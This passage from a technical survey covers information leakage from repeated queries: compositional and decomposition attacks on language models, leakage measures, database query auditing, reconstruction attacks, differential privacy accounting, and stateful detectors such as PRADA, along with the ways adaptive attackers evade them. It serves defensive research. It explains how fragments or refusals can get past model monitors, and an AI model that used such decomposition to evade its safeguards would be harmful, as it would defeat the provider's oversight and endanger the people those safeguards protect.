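*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines a similar problem in systems of several AI agents, each with its own store of data. An adversary who questions the agents one by one can infer a secret that none of the stores contains. The paper calls this compositional leakage if the adversary reconstructs the secret with high accuracy and no single agent revealed it. Because the definition includes what the adversary already knew, it is close to the capability definition with the set K of prior knowledge.

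*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses the leakage per answer to estimate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. If a secret has M equally likely values, the attacker accepts a probability δ of being wrong, and each answer leaks I bits independently of the others, the attacker needs at least [(1 − δ) log₂ M − 1]/I queries. For 1,000 possible salaries, a 10% chance of error and 0.1 bits per answer, this is about 80 queries. The assumption of independence is essential. Each half of the split bit leaks 0 bits on its own, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no number of queries could reveal the secret.

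Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula, log₂(1/δ)/I, is simpler, but it cannot be right in general. If a model states a secret bit, it leaks one bit and the attacker learns the secret with no error after one query. According to the formula, the attacker would need seven queries to reduce the error to 1%. Kaneko and Baldwin report that in tests on seven models, the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed was roughly inversely proportional to leakage. Those attacks, which included jailbreaks and the extraction of hidden instructions, each ended with one successful reply, so the tests don't show how the leakage of separate fragments adds up.

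### Answering at random, and what it costs

The 2024 preprint describes a defence that meets a limit on single answers. It borrows from randomised response, a survey technique that protects people by adding chance to their replies. The model answers a query with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, with

t = ε/(leakage of the worst single answer),

or t = 1 if the ratio is greater than 1.

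Suppose a provider allows 0.5 nats of leakage in total over 10 queries. If D is zero and leakage adds up across queries, each query can leak at most 0.05 nats. If the worst single answer would leak 1 nat, then t is 0.05, and the model answers 5% of requests. Honest users whose queries go through the mechanism get 5% of the benefit they would otherwise get. The provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive queries, but many honest users send those too.

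Even this strict limit holds only on average. An attacker who happens to receive the worst answer learns the full nat. The limit also covers only ten queries, so someone has to count the queries of everyone who can pool answers. It does not protect the split bit, because no single answer there leaks anything, so t is 1 and the model gives out both halves.

The calculation assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing, but real refusals are often not empty. In tests reported in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the sub-questions and fully refused 2%, yet its combined answers still compared well with other models' in usefulness to a simulated attacker. A mechanism of this kind would need refusals that contain no hints.

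Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any defence of this type can be. They assume an honest user benefits by learning about some subject of her own. From one reply, she can learn at most the sum of three quantities: the permitted leakage ε, the uncertainty about her subject that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the malicious question, and what an attacker learns from the reply about permissible conclusions. This bound must hold for every malicious question and every attacker in the family, so the smallest sum sets the limit.

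If the honest user's subject has little to do with any malicious question, the second quantity is large and the theorem hardly restricts her. If she asks about exactly what the attacker wants to know, that quantity is zero, and she can learn only ε plus whatever the reply adds about permissible conclusions. This describes the dual-use problem in terms of information, since in a matched benign query the honest user's subject and the attacker's are largely the same. The theorem gives no estimate of how often that happens.

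### What a provider would have to know

Calculating IIL requires a list of the forbidden answers. A multiple-choice test comes with one, but for malware the set A would contain every text that includes a working implementation, which nobody can list. An alternative is to narrow the question to a yes-or-no fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) defines a game in which an adversary tries to infer such a fact about a model's hidden context, the text it has been given to work with, from its harmless outputs. For payroll, the fact might be whether the new employee earns more than 65,000. The list is then trivial, but this approach works better for withheld facts than for withheld abilities.

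The attackers' priors are harder to specify. For a manager who already knows the total without the new employee, one more answer reveals the entire salary. If the family of priors includes people who know all but one piece of every secret, almost any useful answer will break the limit, but if it leaves them out, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Deciding what belongs in K poses the same difficulty, except that priors require probabilities as well as a list.

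The probabilities in the 2024 experiment came from a language model. A person's beliefs are much harder to measure, and there is no reason to expect them to change as the model's do. Even for a language model, the probability it gives to option B may be a poor indicator of whether it could carry out a task for which B is one relevant fact.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* measures risk without reference to beliefs. It fixes a distribution of queries and a composer, a person or program that combines k answers into one result. The risk is the probability that this result falls in a forbidden set. The paper compares this risk with that of an ideal reference model that reproduces the answers implicit in its training data. If the real model's answers to allowed queries have an average excess loss of Δ nats relative to the reference model, the two risks differ by at most √(kΔ/2).

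With eight answers and an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the largest possible difference is 0.2. If the reference risk were 0.5, the real model's risk would lie between 0.3 and 0.7. With 200 answers the bound is 1, so it restricts nothing. Nobody can observe the reference model either, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why better models may supply better fragments than for measuring a particular service.

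This kind of risk also has no baseline for what the composer could do without the answers. If the composer could produce the forbidden result alone, the risk would be 1 however little the answers helped. In the paper's experiments, the composer was fixed and language models judged which of two combined results gave more practical help. Within two families of models, results built from the larger models' answers tended to win. Such comparisons can rank models, but they don't measure how much any one model reveals.

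### Leakage without a prior

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, start from the chance of a correct guess. Let X be the sensitive data and Y what an attacker observes. The attacker wants to guess some feature of X, but the system's designer does not know which one. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can multiply the chance of a correct guess, taken over every feature the attacker might want. They prove that it equals

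L(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x).

For each possible observation y, we take its probability under the value of x that makes it most likely. We then add up these probabilities and take the logarithm of the sum. The prior affects the result only by determining which values of x are possible.

Suppose a reply reports a secret bit correctly 75% of the time. The maximal leakage is log(0.75 + 0.75), or 0.41 nats. For an attacker who thought both values equally likely, the reply raises the chance of guessing right from 0.5 to 0.75, and the leakage is the log of that factor of 1.5. An attacker who was already 90% sure of the bit may gain nothing, but the same limit covers both attackers, so the designer can state it without knowing what either believes.

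Issa and colleagues use an example by Geoffrey Smith to show how mutual information can mislead. The secret is 80 random bits. One system reveals the whole secret with probability 1/8 and otherwise reveals only that this did not happen. Another always reveals the first 11 bits. The mutual information is about 10.2 bits for the first system and 11 for the second, so the first appears slightly safer. But an attacker has at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the secret with the first system, and only a 1 in 2^69 chance with the second. Maximal leakage is about 77 bits for the first and 11 for the second, which correctly ranks the second as safer.

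They also prove that maximal leakage stays the same if the attacker can make several guesses, or picks the feature to guess only after seeing the answer. It is therefore a better measure than IIL when the attacker can test candidates.

For several observations there is a conditional form. The leakage of Y to someone who already has Z is

L(X→Y|Z) = log max_z Σ_y max_x P(y|x, z),

which takes the worst case over the earlier answers z. The total leakage of Y and Z is at most L(X→Z) + L(X→Y|Z). For the split bit, the first answer leaks 0, and the second leaks 0.69 nats to someone who has the first, so the bound gives the right total. One may drop the condition and add up separate leakages only if the answers are independent once X is fixed. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) extends composition to analyses chosen in the light of earlier results.

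A provider that cannot see the earlier answers can get the required independence by treating more information as sensitive. If X consists of both S and R, then X determines both answers, and each leaks 0.69 nats about X. Adding the two leakages now gives a valid limit of 1.39 nats. But the provider has to use half its leakage budget on R, which is only a coin toss.

When X determines the answer, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If X is the whole payroll file and the annual total could take a million values, one total leaks 13.8 nats, while the new employee's salary, with eight possible values, holds only 2.1 nats. A leakage budget small enough to protect her salary would forbid releasing even one total, although that total reveals almost nothing about her to someone who doesn't know the other salaries.

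*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) reduces this excess by measuring leakage about one named secret instead of every possible feature of the data. The paper proves that this leakage also adds up over several releases, including releases chosen adaptively. Unlike maximal leakage, this measure requires a provider to name the facts it wants to withhold, but that is probably easier than describing what attackers believe.

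Adding up leakage can also overstate the total. If ten independent replies each report the same bit with 75% accuracy, their separate maximal leakages sum to 4.1 nats, but a bit holds only 0.69 nats. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) describes the limit that the total approaches as such observations accumulate, and how fast. If a service answers the same person thousands of times, a simple sum could exceed any sensible leakage budget long before the person has learned much.

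All these formulas also need P(y|x), the probability of each answer y for each possible state x of the sensitive data. A company can work this out for a payroll file. When the withheld thing is the ability to produce malware, it is much less clear what X should be or how to list its possible values. Maximal leakage doesn't require knowing how likely an attacker considers each possibility, but someone still has to list the possibilities.

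Like mutual information, maximal leakage averages over answers, and Issa and colleagues say that their designer tolerates a revealing answer if it is rare enough. A provider may not want to tolerate that for a very dangerous secret. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) measures the leakage of each individual outcome, and its average gives back the original measure. But *Statistic Maximal Leakage* points out that the pointwise version requires a known prior distribution for the data, so a provider that wants a limit on every answer must specify the prior after all.

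## What database privacy research knows about repeated queries

Hospitals, employers and census bureaus often want to publish totals and averages without revealing anyone's record, so database researchers have studied for decades how individually harmless answers can be combined to reveal one. In 1979, Denning and colleagues described "trackers", which isolate one person by comparing permitted counts (cited in Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, *QuerySnout*, 2022). *QuerySnout* defines an attack on a database as a collection of queries and a rule for combining the answers. This is close to the definition of a composite attack over texts, where the structure S is the combining rule.

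Database users write their queries in a formal language, so a program can often calculate exactly what someone can deduce from a set of answers. No program can do that for answers in ordinary English, so defenders of a language model lack this advantage.

### Checking a query against earlier answers

A query auditor is a program that checks what the answers given to a user reveal in combination. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor examines a finished collection of queries and answers, so it finds disclosures only after they have happened. An online auditor receives each query before the database answers it, and refuses the query if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose something forbidden.

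Offline auditing is the closest match in database research to detecting composite attacks. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) describe an auditor who is given a "forbidden view", the part of a database that should have stayed confidential, and a batch of queries the database has already answered. The auditor must decide whether the batch as a whole is suspicious. They consider several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how reliably they detect disclosures and how hard they are to compute.

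The amount of computation depends on the type of data. Suppose users may ask for sums. If the secret values can be any real numbers, each answer is a linear equation, and ordinary algebra shows quickly whether the equations fix any value. Yes-or-no secrets are harder to audit. Shmatikov gives the example of four secrets with three published sums:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

If the secrets can be any real numbers, these equations have many solutions and determine none of the values. If each secret must be 0 or 1, the last two equations make x and y equal, and the first then requires both to be 0. So w and z are both 1, and the three sums reveal every secret. Deciding whether such sums determine a 0-or-1 secret is coNP-complete in general, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

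In a faster test, the auditor answers only if every secret has a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values would leave all the answers unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either one. The auditor refuses some safe queries, because answers can be safe even when a secret has no such partner.

A capability ledger for a language model avoids this computation. The hard part is filling the ledger from ordinary text, which database auditors never have to do.

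### Refusals that give the secret away

Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, a, b and c, and an auditor refuses any query whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the largest of the three and learns that max(a, b, c) = 9. He then asks for max(a, b). If the answer is 9, the auditor releases it, because the user still can't tell which of a and b equals 9. If the answer is less than 9, releasing it would show that c = 9, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so the user can infer from the refusal that c = 9.

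Shmatikov's slides include two similar examples by Kobbi Nissim. In one, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15, and the auditor then refuses to reveal the largest. The auditor would refuse only if all three equal 5. In the other, the secrets lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from learning a value to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two secrets and the auditor refuses, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. The user then learns that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

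As a remedy, *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes an auditor that decides whether to refuse by using only the earlier queries, the answers already released and the new query, without looking at the new query's true answer. The user has the same information and could predict the refusal, so it tells him nothing about the data. In the example, the auditor checks whether any possible value of max(a, b) would disclose a secret. A value of 7 would, so the auditor refuses, even if the true value is 9 and answering would be harmless.

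This protection can block many harmless queries. Suppose the secrets are yes-or-no facts, and a user asks how many of 20 patients have a certain disease. An answer of 20 would disclose every patient's status. A simulatable auditor decides without using the true count, so it can never rule out that answer. If it allows no disclosure at all, it must refuse every query of this kind. An auditor that uses the true count could answer most of them, but its refusals would then leak information. A practical auditor therefore has to allow some small change in the user's beliefs, which requires a measure of leakage. Later work looked for more flexible rules. For example, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a mechanism that handles mixtures of sums, maxima and minima and whose refusals disclose nothing.

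Refusals can also reveal information when a monitor guards a language model. If the monitor refuses C because a user already holds A and B, the user can infer that C belongs with what he has. How much more he can learn depends on what information the monitor uses. A ledger that records capabilities from the requests alone behaves like a simulatable auditor. Anyone with the provider's catalogue of protected tasks could predict its refusals, so they reveal part of the catalogue but nothing about the answer the model would have given.

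Isak and Dressman propose a monitor that reads the model's draft answer, but such a monitor can leak more information. If it blocks a draft only when the draft confirms a user's guess about a colleague's salary, the block confirms the guess. A provider could prevent this by basing the decision to block on the request and the history alone, but it would then refuse some requests that the model would have answered harmlessly.

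### Reconstructing a database from accurate answers

A database can also add errors to its answers instead of refusing to give them. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors do not protect the data if the database answers enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with n people who each have one secret bit, such as whether the person has a certain disease. The attacker knows enough other facts to tell the people apart. He asks counting queries, such as how many people over 50 in one district have the disease, and each answer may be wrong by up to αn.

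Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and every answer it gives is within αn of the true count. An attacker who can ask all 2^n possible counting queries can recover the bits of all but 4αn people by finding any assignment of bits that agrees with every answer to within αn. If the errors are at most 5% of n, he gets at least 80% of the bits right.

Suppose his assignment is wrong about more than 4αn people. Then it either misses more than 2αn people who have the disease or wrongly includes more than 2αn who don't. One of his queries counted the people with the disease in exactly that group, and the count under his assignment differs from the true count by more than 2αn. But both counts lie within αn of the published answer, so they can't differ by more than 2αn. His assignment is therefore wrong about at most 4αn people.

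For 100 people, this attack would take about 10^30 queries. The theorem's practical version needs only a number of random queries proportional to n, but it requires more accurate answers. With high probability, the attacker can then use a standard optimisation method to efficiently recover all but α²n² of the bits, up to a constant factor. This is useful when the error αn is well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so the errors must be well below 100 people, or 1% of the population.

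Making only some of the answers inaccurate also doesn't help much. According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker with unlimited computing power can still reconstruct the data if just 51% of the answers have only small errors, and an efficient attack is possible if 75% do. They also describe successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system for protecting private data, and a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 that led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

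A database that answers fewer queries can avoid the heavy noise the theorem requires. Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that this noise is necessary unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the database. They considered such a limit increasingly realistic because databases were growing. Some kinds of query, such as histograms, also reveal less and allow more accurate answers.

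Preventing reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose a database calculates all its answers from the same random half of its records. It can answer an enormous number of queries to within 5%, and no attacker can recover 75% of everyone's secrets, because the other half of the records is never used. But the answers might reveal everything about the people whose records are used.

The theorem applies directly to a language model that answers statistical questions about private records. It is much less relevant to misuse in general, because the proof needs every answer to be an approximate sum of secret bits, and instructions and code are not sums of this kind. Reconstructing a database of 10,000 people also takes thousands of queries, whereas the abstract task h takes three, so a query limit that protected the database would not protect h.

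### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what answers can reveal about any one person. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set of outputs T,

P[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ T].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105. An observer who is 50% sure that a colleague has cancer, and who knows every other record, can become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the answer. The limit of 1.105 holds for every answer, whatever the observer believed beforehand, whereas mutual information and maximal leakage are averages over answers.

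Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who can see how many staff are receiving treatment for cancer. If the count rises on the day a new employee arrives, the employer may conclude that she has cancer. A differentially private system would add random noise to each count. For ε = 0.1, it could draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10, which has a standard deviation of about 14. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 20, so the employer learns very little from a rise of 1. If the true count is 300, the noisy count is still fairly accurate.

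Repeated queries weaken this protection. If the employer could obtain 100 separately blurred versions of the same count, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation from 14 to 1.4. The basic composition theorem bounds the total privacy loss by adding up the values of ε. Two neighbouring datasets give any particular answer with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If each answer has its own independent noise, the factors multiply, so for k answers the factor is at most e^(kε). For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10.

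Steinke shows that no smaller limit covers every possible set of outputs. But the limit is rarely reached. In his example, reaching it requires the noise to be positive in all k answers, which happens with probability 2^−k. A smaller limit is possible if one accepts a small probability δ that it fails. This is called approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and its definition adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

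Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the best-known theorem of this kind, advanced composition, in 2010. If each of k answers is ε-differentially private, the total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

except for an added failure probability δ′. The first term grows only with the square root of k because separate answers often point in opposite directions. One makes it look more likely that the employee has cancer and the next makes it look less likely, so much of the evidence cancels out. On average, however, the evidence points towards the truth, and the second term accounts for this slow drift.

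The following totals use ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001:

| Number of queries | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

With these settings, basic composition gives the lower total for up to 28 queries, and advanced composition does for more than 28. Both totals for 100 queries are weak guarantees. With a total of 10, an observer's belief could rise from 50% to more than 99.99%, and with 5.85 it could still rise to 99.7%. These percentages are upper limits, and most observers would learn far less. Keeping the total for 100 queries at 1 under basic composition would require ε = 0.01 for each query, which means noise with a standard deviation of 141. Under advanced composition, ε could be about 0.02, which would halve the noise.

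Even constant-factor savings can make a substantial difference in practice, so *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) looks for exact totals of privacy loss. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that advanced composition grows at the right rate but isn't exact, and states the optimal result from later work.

### Why these guarantees add up

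Glukhov and colleagues needed an extra term, D, for the dependence between answers when they tried to add up leakage. Differential privacy needs no such term because its definition already allows for an observer who knows every other record. In the example of the split bit, suppose the secret bit S and the random bit R are two people's records. With R fixed, changing S always changes the exclusive-or of the two, so an answer that gives the exact exclusive-or cannot satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, whether or not the user has asked for R.

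Schemes without this precaution can fail when someone combines their outputs. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) tested k-anonymity in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. This scheme publishes records in groups of at least k people who look alike in details such as age and postcode. In their example, two hospitals in one city each publish patient data in this form. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives and that she visited both hospitals. In the first hospital's data she could be any of four patients, whose conditions are AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. In the second hospital's data she could be any of six, whose conditions are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis.

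Each hospital followed its own rule correctly, and the attack can succeed even if neither knows that the other has published anything. It works because both publish exact diagnoses and the employer can tell which group Alice belongs to. Ganta and colleagues confirmed the weakness on two census databases, for k-anonymity and two stricter variants. They stress that the designers of these schemes did not intend them for independent releases. Differentially private releases would have resisted the attack without any coordination between the hospitals.

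Randomness alone does not achieve this. Suppose a hospital publishes the complete record of one patient, chosen at random from n. Changing any one patient's record alters the probability of any result by at most 1/n, which looks negligible for a large hospital, but the chosen patient loses all privacy. Steinke similarly criticizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, as too insensitive to rare but revealing answers.

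Database designers can assume such a well-informed observer and still publish useful totals, because each person contributes little to a total. In a company of 10,000, the noise that hides one employee barely changes a count of several thousand, and the relative error is even smaller in larger databases. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, ask how many records a database needs to give answers that are both private and reasonably accurate. For the averages of d yes-or-no attributes, the number must grow roughly with √d, compared with log d if privacy doesn't matter. So a database that publishes a hundred times as many averages needs about ten times as many people. For larger sets of queries, cleverly designed noise can keep the number of records needed growing only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

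A provider can't make the same trade-off for h. If it assumes that every user already knows two of the three pieces, it must refuse A, B and C to everyone, because any of them could be the missing piece. Adding more data to the model doesn't make any piece less important. Adding noise doesn't help either, because a function with small random errors may be useless to an honest programmer.

### Budgets for questions chosen along the way

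Composition theorems let the owner of a database set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε. With a budget of 1 and basic composition, users could ask ten questions at ε = 0.1, or five at ε = 0.2 with more accurate answers. Steinke compares this to dividing up money, because a more accurate answer to one question leaves less of the budget for the others.

The standard theorems allow a user to choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but they require the values of ε to be fixed in advance. In practice, analysts choose ε as they go. They may ask a rough question first and then, depending on the result, use a larger ε to ask a precise one. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and stops answering before the total exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and gives a running upper limit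 on the privacy lost so far.

Suppose the budget is 1 and a user has spent 0.7. A filter based on basic composition would allow another query at 0.3 but refuse one at 0.4. The filter uses only the values of ε, so the refusal discloses nothing about the data, as with a simulatable auditor. It adds these values as before, and *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking differential privacy while a program runs, confirms that choosing them along the way does not make the total worse. With advanced composition, choosing them along the way makes the total slightly worse. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* also proves that an odometer must sometimes give a worse limit than a filter by a small factor, whatever its design.

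Adaptive queries matter for language models too, because an attacker can choose each fragment after reading the last answer. A monitor that refuses the request that would complete h works like a filter, while one that reports to a human reviewer that a user has two of the three pieces works like an odometer.

In a differentially private system, the designer chooses the noise and so knows ε exactly. A model provider has no such figure for each answer and has to estimate how much it contributes to h, which depends on what the user already has. Asking for A a second time adds nothing, while C may contribute little alone but be decisive after A and B. Adding up a fixed score for each answer would therefore penalise a student who keeps returning to one topic, and could miss an attacker who needs only three answers.

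A privacy budget also never refills, because users can keep what they have learned. When it runs out, the owner of a database can stop answering questions about that dataset, but a company that has promised customers years of service can't easily do the same. Resetting the budget every month would help honest customers, but an attacker could wait for each reset and then continue.

### Rules based on what someone has already read

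Organisations also restrict access according to what a person has already read, without calculating any leakage. The best-known example is the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash formalised in 1989 for firms that advise competing companies. The firm sorts its clients into conflict-of-interest classes, for example with Bank 1 and Bank 2 in one class and an oil company in another. A new consultant may read any client's files. Once she has read Bank 1's files, she may no longer read Bank 2's, but she may still read the oil company's.

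This rule is easy to automate because the system only has to record which companies' files each consultant has opened. It can also explain every refusal. A provider could treat the pieces of h similarly by refusing the last missing piece to anyone who already has the others. The original rule is stricter, because opening one company's files blocks access to those of every other company in its class. Applied to h, it would deny B and C to anyone who had ever asked for A. If A were common programming knowledge, this would affect a large share of users.

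The policy also relies on conditions that a model provider usually lacks. A consulting firm knows who its employees are and which client each file concerns. It can't stop two consultants from talking, but it can forbid them to share client information and dismiss them if they do. A model provider may know its customers only by an email address, and it has much less power over them.

US rules on classified information come even closer to the definition of a composite attack. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. In the notation of transcripts, this resembles a case in which LocalBad is 0 for every item but Fail is 1 for the whole.

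The order leaves the decision to trained officials, who can examine a particular compilation and consider what an adversary could learn from it. This is reasonable for an unusual report but would be far too slow for a service that answers millions of people. A provider could, however, reserve human judgement for the few cases that an automatic monitor selects. Officials also can't classify a compilation they never see, such as one that somebody assembles privately from unclassified items.

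### Hiding a record or hiding a fact

Differential privacy is designed to let people learn facts about the world. Suppose a differentially private analysis of hospital records shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a particular smoker more because it believes he is more likely to fall ill. Under differential privacy, this isn't a loss of his privacy, because the analysis would have reached almost the same conclusion without his record. Bun and colleagues similarly describe the field's purpose as allowing rich statistical analysis while protecting individuals.

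Creţu and colleagues build this distinction into their experiments by giving the target person a random value for the secret attribute. An attacker without access to the database would then guess a yes-or-no secret correctly 50% of the time. Without this randomization, the attacker might succeed through general patterns, such as a link between age and illness, that would work even if the target's record were not in the database.

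Someone trying to prevent misuse often has to hide the general fact itself. Whether a dangerous method works doesn't depend on whose record or document describes it. Training a language model with differential privacy would not remove such knowledge. If the guarantee covers single documents at ε = 0.1 and a thousand documents describe the same method, the guarantee for all of them together is only ε = 100, which allows the model to learn the method thoroughly. The guarantee could be useful if only one document contained the secret, but a provider that knew of such a document could leave it out.

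So differential privacy is the right tool when a model answers questions about private records, including the payroll totals, if users can accept approximate figures. A provider that wants to withhold abilities can use differential privacy's accounting methods, but the privacy guarantee does not apply to abilities.

Privacy accounting depends on whose queries the provider counts together. If three users each have a privacy budget of 1 and pool their answers, the group has a budget of 3. A database owner can solve this by setting one budget for the data and counting every user's queries against it.

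For a language model, the equivalent would be one ledger for h that covers all users. Students and programmers would soon fill in A and B, and the provider would then have to refuse C to everyone, which would harm honest users as much as a stateless rule against C. The provider can use a history to distinguish attackers from other people only if it keeps separate ledgers, and then the protection is limited by how much the provider knows about who is working together.

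## What earlier detectors of suspicious query sequences achieved

Researchers kept histories of each account's queries before composite attacks on language models became a concern. They were trying to stop two older threats that take many queries: searching for an input that fools a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and copying a model by collecting its answers.

Suppose an attacker wants to alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that a classifier labels it a cat. He can't see inside the model and gets only a label for each picture he sends. From the label he learns which side of the line between "dog" and "cat" the picture is on, but not how far away the line is or which change would bring the picture closer to it. To find out, he has to send many pictures that differ only slightly. An attacker who wants to copy a model uses its answers as labelled examples to train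 his own. A few examples are of little use, but thousands may produce a usable copy. In both cases a single query may seem ordinary, so researchers looked for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries.

### Flagging near-duplicate queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for the first threat. It keeps a separate history for each account. An encoder, which is a neural network trained to place similar-looking pictures close together, turns every query x into a list of 256 numbers, E(x). The detector then finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that lie closest to x and averages their distances:

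d(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖,

where the sum runs over those 50 queries. If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the provider can close the account.

The detector uses an encoder because a slight rotation changes many of a picture's pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would make two nearly identical pictures seem far apart. The encoder is less sensitive to such changes. It also lets the provider store short lists of numbers instead of its users' pictures.

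Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny color pictures in ten categories, against two well-known search methods, NES and the Boundary Attack. NES took about 325,000 queries on average to find a suitable picture and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288. Both methods always succeeded, but only because the test let the attacker continue after each detection, as if with a new account. In practice, an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture.

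These figures amount to about one detection per 51 queries with either method. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison before it can flag anything, so this is close to the fastest possible rate.

The false-positive rate is harder to interpret. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the pictures if someone sent the whole training set in random order. Because this is a rate per query, a service that answers ten million queries a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day if real customers triggered the detector equally often. The training pictures are also largely unrelated, whereas a real customer might send twenty photographs of the same dog. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a service might need a lower rate.

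A higher threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Developers usually choose the encoder and the threshold by trial and error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this trade-off by deriving upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of encoders.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries. Disguised versions of NES still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Later evaluations with adaptive attackers were less encouraging, and their general conclusion is the title of a 2023 paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. No detector of this kind can catch an attacker who does the whole search on their own model and sends the provider only the finished picture.

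### Testing the distribution of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is designed to detect the second threat, copying. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. It then examines how all these distances are distributed, whereas Chen's detector flags small distances.

Once a client has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when data follow a normal distribution and lower when they don't. If W falls below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

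Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary queries to pass this test because the distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed. The copying methods they studied generate artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, so certain distances occur far too often. However, the mathematical result applies to pairs of random points, while PRADA uses the distance to the nearest earlier query. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether honest use produces a normal distribution.

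The researchers protected two models, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that recognises German traffic signs. Two of the attacks, TRAMER and PAPERNOT, came from earlier research, and the researchers devised T-RND and COLOR themselves. The last four columns of the table give the number of queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

| Model | δ | False-positive rate | TRAMER | PAPERNOT | T-RND | COLOR |
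|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without the driving test | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The paper's summary claims that PRADA detects all prior attacks with no false positives. This is true of the two earlier attacks, but on traffic signs PRADA detected T-RND only at the highest threshold. At that threshold it also raised many false alarms in a test that imitated a self-driving car. The car sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached, so similar pictures arrived in groups. The 0.1% in the last row excludes this test.

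The false-positive rates apply to each block of 50 queries. At a rate of 0.6%, a client who sent 6,000 queries would set off 0.7 false alarms on average, which is a lot if each alarm closes an account.

In most of the attacks, PRADA raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched from ordinary pictures to artificial ones. On the digit model, the PAPERNOT and T-RND attackers began with 100 ordinary pictures, and PRADA detected them 20 or 30 queries after the switch. An attacker who never switches may not set off the alarm. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA fails to detect several general copying methods, including one simulated by showing pictures of clothes to a digit classifier. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most defences against copying still assume that an attacker's queries look unlike ordinary ones, and proposes one that does not.

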